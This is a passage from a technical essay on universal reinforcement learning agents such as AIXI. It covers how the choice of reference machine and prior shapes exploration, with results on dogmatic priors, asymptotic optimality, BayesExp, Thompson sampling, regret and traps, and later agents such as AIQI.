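The bad machines do well on this test. The dogmatic machine can run every program of the ordinary machine with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. To simulate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of itself, the policy π and the number ε, plus a constant. This description is short for a policy like "do nothing". Leike adds the Gödel prior to the comparison in his thesis.

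| Bad prior | Extra bits to run ordinary programs on the bad machine (upper bound) | What the ordinary machine must describe, besides itself, to run the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | the number m |
| Dogmatic | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | the policy π and the number ε |
| Gödel | 0 | Peano arithmetic |

A stricter limit is only a partial fix, because two bits are enough for ε = 1/4, and an agent that expects a value of 0.3 from obeying will then still obey.

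The test also assumes that we already have a reference machine we trust. If that machine is dogmatic, a short compiler to it is no reason to prefer another machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the requirement only replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a reference machine.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do without a trusted machine. One can picture his idea as a random walk among universal machines, where each step goes from one machine to another that it imitates, and shorter compilers make a step more likely. If the walk had a stationary distribution (stable long-run proportions of visits to each machine), it would show which machines the others imitate most easily, without anyone having to choose a starting point. Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful" because no such distribution exists.

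Philosophers have the same argument about prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what should follow a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine with different basic operations, the program for the second sequence is shorter, and a predictor using that machine may expect a one. Neth sees no principled reason within Solomonoff's theory to prefer the natural machine.

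Neth accepts the usual reply that the predictions converge as the data grow, but points out that Solomonoff priors are uncomputable and that their computable approximations do not always converge. Defenders of the theory therefore cannot have both guaranteed agreement and a usable method.

The reply that agents with different priors will come to agree given enough data fails for AIXI, even without limits on computing. Agents with different priors act differently and so collect different data. If an ordinary AIXI and a dogmatic one had both seen the same long history of obedience, they would agree about what further obedience brings but could still disagree completely about what disobedience would bring.

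### A better prior or a learning phase

Some of the paper's first readers debated alternatives online in 2015. One wanted a prior that was better than just universal, arguing that with the right prior the agent would explore exactly as much as it should without being forced. Another doubted that a single correct prior exists and proposed a learning phase in which the operators override the agent's controls and make it try many different actions.

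Forced exploration works against the dogmatic prior in its original form, since a single reward after a deviation refutes it. But it is unclear how the operators would know when to stop. The advocate of better priors imagined a prior with a large weight on a world just like ours, except that many good things happen if the sun blows up, and no acceptable training would refute that prior.

The same point holds if the hell environment copies ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes deviations from π only after that. Its program needs a few more bits to specify the number of steps, and a learning phase of 999,999 steps then leaves its weight unchanged. The advocate of a learning phase conceded that a ridiculous prior would need a ridiculously long learning phase, and that only some universal priors are good. I think this concedes most of the dispute, since someone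 still has to say which priors are good.

### Why no prior is enough

No choice of machine makes AIXI asymptotically optimal. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy from the current point on approaches the best value achievable from that point as its history grows. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI lacks this property and extended the result to every fixed prior. In Leike's statement of the theorem, for every Bayes-optimal agent whose class contains all computable environments, there is an environment in which, from some step on, the agent always falls short of the best value by 1/2.

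The proof begins with an environment that offers two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and the exploring action gives a run of zero rewards and then returns the agent to where it was. If the agent explores at step t, the run is long enough that at most 1/t of the remaining value lies beyond it.

Suppose this environment is the true one and has a prior weight of 1/1000. Because it is deterministic, the agent's observations never lower that weight, so the agent always expects a value of at least 1/2000 from playing safe. If the agent explored infinitely often, the true value of its policy at the exploring steps would shrink towards zero. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of that value would also shrink, eventually falling below 1/2000. But an agent that maximises expected value never follows a policy when it expects more from another, so it stops exploring for good after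 some step t₀.

A second environment is identical up to t₀, but there the exploring action brings reward 1 forever after that. The agent sees the same history in both environments, plays safe in both, and earns 1/2 in the second when it could earn 1. Orseau named this the "good enough" effect, in which the agent eventually settles for what it has because further exploration no longer seems worthwhile.

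Unlike the dogmatic failure, this one can happen on a natural machine, even if the agent explored a great deal before t₀. It is also milder. The second environment depends on t₀, and therefore on the agent's own prior, and its program has to specify when the change comes. On a natural machine, this environment may well be improbable, in which case an agent that ignores it loses little reward on average. A natural machine could still give us an AIXI that acts sensibly in most of the environments we care about, but it can't guarantee that AIXI will learn to act optimally in all of them.

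### Where a Bayesian agent does learn to act well

In some narrower classes, the guarantee holds without any extra exploration. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that for each step t there is a policy the Bayesian agent could switch to, and that, along the histories the agent itself produces, the loss from switching compared with the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment of the class as t grows. Then the agent's own value also approaches the best achievable. The agent does at least as well as the substitute policy on the weighted average over environments, so if the substitute loses almost nothing in any of them, the agent can't lose much in the true environment, whose weight does not go to zero.

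The main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, which Leike and Hutter named as an exception to the dogmatic prior. In these environments, the agent can always get back to where it was. Suppose there are finitely many states and 100 steps are enough to explore the whole environment to some level of confidence. An agent that looks about 1,000 steps ahead loses roughly a tenth of its horizon if it explores everything from scratch, and one that looks a million steps ahead loses a ten-thousandth. If the horizon grows without limit, the loss shrinks to zero whatever happened before, and the theorem applies.

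The growing horizon is essential. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, something like the dogmatic prior can lock the agent in even here. A bad stretch longer than the horizon deters the agent as much as a permanent hell would.

Leike also writes that the theorem has caused "great confusion", because Hutter's 2005 statement was not explicit about which policy generates the history. If another policy explores enough first, a Bayesian agent that then takes over can act almost optimally. This is similar to the learning phase and has the same weakness, because the right moment to switch depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know.

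### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) builds the switching into the agent. At each step, it compares how much it could expect to learn about which environment it is in by only exploring for a while with a threshold that falls towards zero over time. If the expected learning exceeds the threshold, it explores for a whole effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry only a tiny share of the discount weight. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would.

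This defeats the dogmatic prior. If the prior puts weight 0.99 on hell and 0.01 on everything else, finding out whether hell is real yields about 0.08 bits of information on average. As long as a deviation would settle the question, BayesExp deviates once its threshold falls below 0.08 bits, even though it expects to receive no more reward. If it then receives a single nonzero reward, it can rule out hell.

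Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that its shortfall, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero with probability 1. The proof requires a horizon that grows more slowly than time. Otherwise each bout of exploration would take up a fixed fraction of the time elapsed, and the average would not converge.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights. It then acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, updates its weights, and draws again.

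In the two-lever example, Bonus had weight 1/8 and Trap had weight 1/2 on the second machine, so AIXI pulled the left lever forever. Thompson sampling instead draws Bonus with probability 0.2 and pulls right when it does. Pulling left gives no information, so the probability stays at 0.2 until the first pull on the right, which takes five draws on average.

| Agent (second machine) | Reward per step in the long run, Bonus | Reward per step in the long run, Trap | Asymptotically optimal in both? |
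|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal "in mean" for every countable class of environments and every discount function his setting allows. This means that its expected shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero. To explain the result intuitively, he sorts the candidate environments by the value attainable in each.

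- Some have a best policy that is also nearly best in the true environment. Drawing one of these does no harm.
- Some promise too much. When the agent follows their advice, the rewards disappoint it and these environments lose weight.
- Some promise too little. Following their advice may never refute them, but the agent does better than they predicted whenever it draws a good environment, and that refutes them.

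The true environment never loses all its weight, so good draws keep occurring. This argument is easy to make rigorous when the environments are deterministic. In random environments, a disappointing reward may just be bad luck, so Leike had to use a different, more statistical proof.

Convergence in mean allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become rare. Leike gives an example where Thompson sampling keeps making exploratory moves that lose reward forever, so its shortfall does not go to zero with probability 1. The guarantee holds for every prior, but the waiting time depends on the prior. Under the version of the dogmatic prior in Leike's thesis, the agent draws an environment without the threat of hell about once every 1/ε draws, which is a hundred draws for ε = 0.01 and a billion for ε = 10⁻⁹.

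Leike also connects the result to regret, the total reward an agent misses in its first m steps compared with the best policy for those steps. Regret is sublinear if the average loss per step goes to zero as m grows. No agent has sublinear regret in every environment, because in Hutter's heaven-or-hell example a wrong first action gives a regret of m. Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. This means that if an agent follows even the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best one, its loss from then on, compared with having followed the best policy all along, shrinks toward zero the later it switches. Under this assumption, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret, provided the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than time.

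The assumption is stronger than it sounds because the horizon never grows under ordinary geometric discounting, so recovery in the environment would have to get faster and faster. Leike suggests discount weights that shrink more slowly, such as e^(−√t)/√t.

### What exploring costs

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even where nothing is dangerous. Leike describes a row of levers where the first gives a reward of 1 − ε, exactly one of the n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, a Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future by a little more than 1% per step pulls the first lever forever, and its regret after 100 steps is 1. Thompson sampling tries the other levers until it finds the good one, which takes about 50 tries on average, so its regret is about 50.

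After that it loses nothing more, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.01 per step. Their total losses are equal after about 5,000 steps. So the example shows a real loss from exploring, but only for an agent that cares little about rewards as far ahead as step 5,000.

Traps are a more serious objection. In the table above, Thompson sampling ends up with zero reward in Trap but still counts as asymptotically optimal. Once it has pulled the right lever, every action is worth 0, so the agent achieves the best value still available. AIXI, which is not asymptotically optimal, keeps earning 0.5 per step there.

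This happens with any asymptotically optimal agent, because it has to investigate every trap in case one hides something valuable. Leike, using a formulation by the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes that an agent in an environment with traps must either fall into one or give up asymptotic optimality. Leike and Hutter had already objected in 2015 that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be "extremely costly or dangerous".

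Asymptotic optimality also ignores any finite stretch of time, so an agent can waste its first billion steps and still satisfy it. Leike calls it the only nontrivial and objective notion of optimality for the general problem, but leaves open what a good criterion would be. I find the objection from traps convincing. One of the 2015 commenters imagined an experiment that would decide between two theories of physics but destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether to run it surely depends on the first theory's probability, which a criterion that ignores the prior cannot take into account.

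### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the agent's beliefs to include itself as part of the world. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so it can reason about others who are reasoning about it. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge to the truth if its prior gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself, a condition called a grain of truth. The paper constructs a class of universes that satisfies this condition.

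The agents then converge to approximately best responses to their own beliefs. This result concerns several agents learning together, and it does not remove the problem in the 2015 paper, because a reference machine still defines the prior and the agent with its hand on the left lever is also playing a best response to its beliefs.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), Kim and Lee prove a form of asymptotic optimality for their agent, AIQI. They say that all the established optimal agents in this field, including one that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, use an explicit model of the environment. AIQI has no such model and instead uses its past actions and the rewards that followed to predict the total discounted reward over the next H steps for each action it could take now. Like AIXI, it predicts with a Bayesian mixture, but the mixture is over ways of predicting rewards rather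 than over environments. It picks a random action with a small fixed probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest prediction.

Kim and Lee show that, for any ε above 0, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its shortfall eventually stays within ε with probability 1. This again requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture must contain the correct predictor of the rewards that AIQI's own behaviour will produce. AIXI cannot match this result. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy achieves it for ε below 1/4.

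AIQI's random actions rule out permanent dogmatism but also expose it to traps. With τ = 0.01 and two levers, it pulls the right lever at random about once in 200 steps. It can discover the better lever this way in Bonus, but in Trap it loses all later reward after the first such pull.
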